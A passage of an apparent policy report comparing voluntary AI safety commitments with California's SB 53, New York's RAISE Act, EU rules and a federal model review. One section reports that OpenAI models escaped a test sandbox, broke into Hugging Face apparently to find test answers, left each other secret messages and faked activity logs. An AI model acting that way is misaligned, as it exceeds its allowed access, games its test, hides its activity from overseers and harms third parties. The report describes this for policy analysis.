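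Confidential testing could also make companies easier to compare if the same tester examines several of them. SecureBio has published virology scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a single chart, treating refusals the same way for every model. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are close together at the top. To establish this from the two companies' cards alone, a reader would have had to check how each company counted refusals.

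### Rating the three instruments

The ratings below cover what companies had published by December 2026. The White House column covers system cards, the Hiroshima column covers answers to the OECD questionnaire, and the Seoul column covers safety frameworks. System cards also respond to the Hiroshima code, so a more generous rater could raise some of the Hiroshima ratings.

| Test | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
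|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | Weak: companies choose their own tests | Strong: the OECD gives everyone one form | Fair: all promised thresholds, but each chose its own risks |
| Same kind of thing | Fair: each card covers a named model, but testers may use different versions of it | Weak: some answers cover a whole company and others one model | Strong: each framework sets out one company's rules |
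| Similar dates | Weak: a card follows a release, so rivals' cards can be months apart | Fair: updates are yearly, but models change faster | Fair: the first deadline was shared, but later revisions were not |
| Shared measures | Fair: some tests are shared, but companies score refusals differently | Weak: the form records practices, not test results | Weak: "meaningful" and "severe" have no common scale |
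| The document exists | Strong: everyone can see a release that has no card | Strong: the OECD keeps a dated public list | Strong: the signatories and the deadline are public |
| It contains the promised items | Fair: readers can tick off topics, but one sentence may cover several | Fair: readers can see each answer, but some are only links | Fair: readers can find the thresholds, but many promises use "may" |
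| Outsiders can examine the evidence | Fair: some scores have outside support, but many tests are private | Weak: the OECD does not verify answers | Weak: companies rarely show why they set a threshold where they did |
| The company acts as it says | Fair: specialists can test a released model, but not its internal use | Weak: most of the practices happen out of sight | Weak: outsiders seldom see the decision when a model reaches a threshold |

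## What do later laws and agreements require that the commitments did not?

By December 2026, lawmakers had turned the two main voluntary reports, a safety framework and a report on each new model, into legal duties. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. All three add penalties and make companies tell officials things that the voluntary commitments did not require them to disclose. But much of this new information never reaches the public, and the US government has set up a separate review of new models without publishing its terms.

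### The rules side by side

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the important duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but thought the bill too vague. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a similar law.

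The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and its strictest duties are for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's figure. Companies can follow the accompanying Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the models that pose systemic risk.

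| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Public | Framework, and a report with each new model | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Summary of training data, and summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For officials only | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Much the same | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
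| Model report due | By release | By release | By release, with a short extension in some cases |
| Changes to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | Published with reasons within 30 days | Reasons recorded in a changelog for officials |
| Redactions | Company must describe and justify them | Company must explain them | Allowed in public summaries, but officials normally get the full text |
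| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York fines come from BillTrack50's summary of the bill, and the rules on changes and redactions come from the summary in PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The EU column combines the Act with the Code. A company that rejects the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, must still comply with the Act but can do so in another way. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged.

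### Which promises became duties

The Seoul signatories that never published a safety framework have faced no penalty. In California, a large developer can now be fined for failing to publish a framework or for not following the one it published. The framework must cover ten subjects, most of which were also in the Seoul commitments, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal governance.

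California's law improves on the commitments mainly by defining the risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A covered company can't satisfy the law with a framework that addresses only insecure code and offensive outputs. But each company still sets its own thresholds for these risks, so thresholds described as "meaningful" or "significant" will be as hard to compare as before.

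A frontier developer must now also publish its report on each new model before or at the same time as the release. A system card counts if it contains the required items. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. If the deadline had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, publishing its card 22 days late would have been a violation, assuming that Google had used enough computing power to train the model for the rule to cover it.

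Google might have been able to argue that the release it called "experimental" wasn't a deployment, because California doesn't count giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it. That argument would probably fail for a model open to hundreds of millions of people, but it might work for a trial with a few thousand.

California's trigger also avoids the comparisons with rival models that made the White House scope confusing. Alder, the invented company with three models, would have to report on both A and C if it had trained them with enough computing power, regardless of what its competitors had released. But companies seldom reveal how much computing power they used, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a missing report breaks the law. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem, because they told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its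 annual review of the law, definitions that outsiders can verify.

New York will partly solve this problem. Large developers must register with the state and pay a share of the cost of oversight. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, and it can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The list will at least show the public which companies accept that the law applies to them.

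SB 53 leaves out some of the White House promises. A developer must list a model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, but it doesn't have to disclose the model's limitations, such as a tendency to miss clauses in contracts, or societal risks, such as bias.

The EU AI Act requires more disclosure about training data than the voluntary commitments do. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. They must also give businesses that build on the model information about its abilities and limits. The Act doesn't require them to publish a system card. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the full model report goes to the Commission's AI Office, so officials may learn much more about a model than its users do.

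### What is new

SB 53 makes it illegal for a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. These rules give companies a reason to be more careful about their claims, though they don't let outsiders check those claims. A company that invented a test result for its system card in 2024 would at most have broken a promise, but now the attorney general might also take legal action against it.

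The maximum fine of $1 million is small for such companies, at 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest "large" developer. Legislators cut it from $10 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The fine applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under the law but faces no fine for ignoring them.

The second addition is reporting on models that a company uses only internally, which the voluntary texts largely missed. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose in writing. A set schedule is an improvement on waiting for a release, and Alder would now have to report on model B.

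But these summaries are exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of internal risk, but legislators moved them to the confidential channel. Confidentiality has a good reason behind it when an assessment describes how a model got past a company's defences. It's harder to see why the public shouldn't learn that an assessment exists and whether the company judged the risk acceptable.

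SB 53 also lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The voluntary texts did not require them to reveal that anything was missing. But SB 53 only requires large developers to publish "summaries" of their risk assessments, so a company can leave out an unfavorable result without making a redaction that it would have to explain.

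Companies must report serious incidents, and SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they warn the authorities about a danger or a violation. These employees may be the state's best source of information about such problems. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier California bill would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

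### The first disputes

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk, making it the company's first model to reach that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which called for extra safeguards against model misbehavior at that level.

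OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified it in the system card. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

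The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a card, which is roughly how governments must have hoped the two documents would work together. But the dispute also gives other companies an incentive to write vague rules for themselves, because they can now be fined for breaking a precise rule and could more easily defend themselves if the rule were ambiguous. California's attorney general can counter that incentive by taking a doubtful case to court, but the office would not confirm to Nolan whether it was investigating.

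In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internet while the company was measuring how well they could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report this to California. An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services confirmed at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

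Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. One category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Incidents during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" don't count, and KQED takes this to exclude the attack. A lawyer might reply that a court probably wouldn't find it so simple, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception. Later in August, an independent report by METR found that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state's reading is defensible, but the text also allows other readings.

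The public learned about the attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI, not through SB 53. METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access, on condition that it limited its review to 18 days of activity and did not examine how well the company had responded. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation, which could go further. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing, seven months after the law took effect, that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

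OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. One executive at another AI company suggested that this would also burden OpenAI's smaller rivals. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the proposal would close a gap if companies also had to report what they found.

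### Could Washington override the states?

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to act. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) recounts that two attempts in Congress had already failed when the White House published its own plan for a national standard in March 2026.

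In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives drafted an AI bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, but it would give companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That exchange might be good for public safety, but its effect on public reporting depends on what companies would still have to publish.

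Despite these efforts, SB 53 was still law in November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues advised California on how to implement it (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). They see the law as a first step that should generate evidence for better policy, and they want the state to make sure it hears about enough serious incidents.

### A review that only officials can read

Another executive order, in June 2026, set up the federal government's own arrangement. Companies may give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release so that officials can test them. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. The final order rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

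The result was the unpublished framework that the Protect Democracy Project sued over. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the test for whether a model has advanced hacking abilities is classified, and that the review reportedly excludes open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the government intends to review, had seen a draft and sent joint comments on it, so they helped shape rules that their customers can't read.

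Secrecy does have advantages here. Officials can test for attacks that they would never describe in public, and a company can hand over a dangerous model without teaching criminals how to use it. If the model finds a flaw in widely used software, there may be time to fix the flaw before the model is released. Access to the model also gives officials much better evidence than the summaries California receives, because they can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's account.

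The Seoul commitments paired confidential sharing with public transparency, but the federal review includes only confidential sharing. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objects that people "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance" of the tests. A hospital choosing between two models can't find out whether either passed, or what passing means. The public also can't tell whether officials found a problem and the company released the model anyway, which it would be free to do.

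Much of the secrecy seems unnecessary. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for a public framework and an unclassified explanation of how the review works, with a classified annex if needed. The government could also publish the name of each model it has tested, the test dates, and the broad subjects of the tests without helping hackers.

### Matching the OECD questionnaire to EU law

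A company that reports to the AI Office, two American states and the OECD will want to avoid duplicating work across its four reports. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire with the EU rules. Ségerie and Salter (2026), in *Bridging frameworks*, report that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU regime covers, and that 58% of those align strongly or partially with it.

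The second figure is a share of the first, so only about 46% of all the questions align even partly. A company with a compliance team can still reuse evidence it has gathered for the AI Act to answer the questionnaire. The reverse saves less work, since a completed questionnaire doesn't discharge any duty under the Act.

Reuse could also help the public, because a company could publish some of what it prepares for the AI Office in its OECD answers. But the test results, the most informative parts of a model report, would probably go only to the AI Office.

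### Have the White House commitments expired?

The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", but the White House text doesn't specify whose regulations count or whether one commitment can lapse while the others continue. A company could now argue that SB 53 and the EU rules have replaced its promise to report on new models.

The argument that later laws have replaced the voluntary commitments is fairly good for tests of catastrophic risk, which large developers must now report in California. It is weak for limitations and societal risks, because no California rule makes companies publish either, and the EU rules on limitations mostly provide information to businesses and officials. SB 53 also applies only to companies that train very large models. That probably excludes White House signatories such as Palantir and Stability AI,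 for which hardly anything has replaced the commitment.

The clause could matter most if Congress passes a law on AI reporting. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a national law with weak reporting duties could cancel California's requirements and also give companies a reason to treat their 2023 promises as expired. The public would then be entitled to less information than before the law passed.
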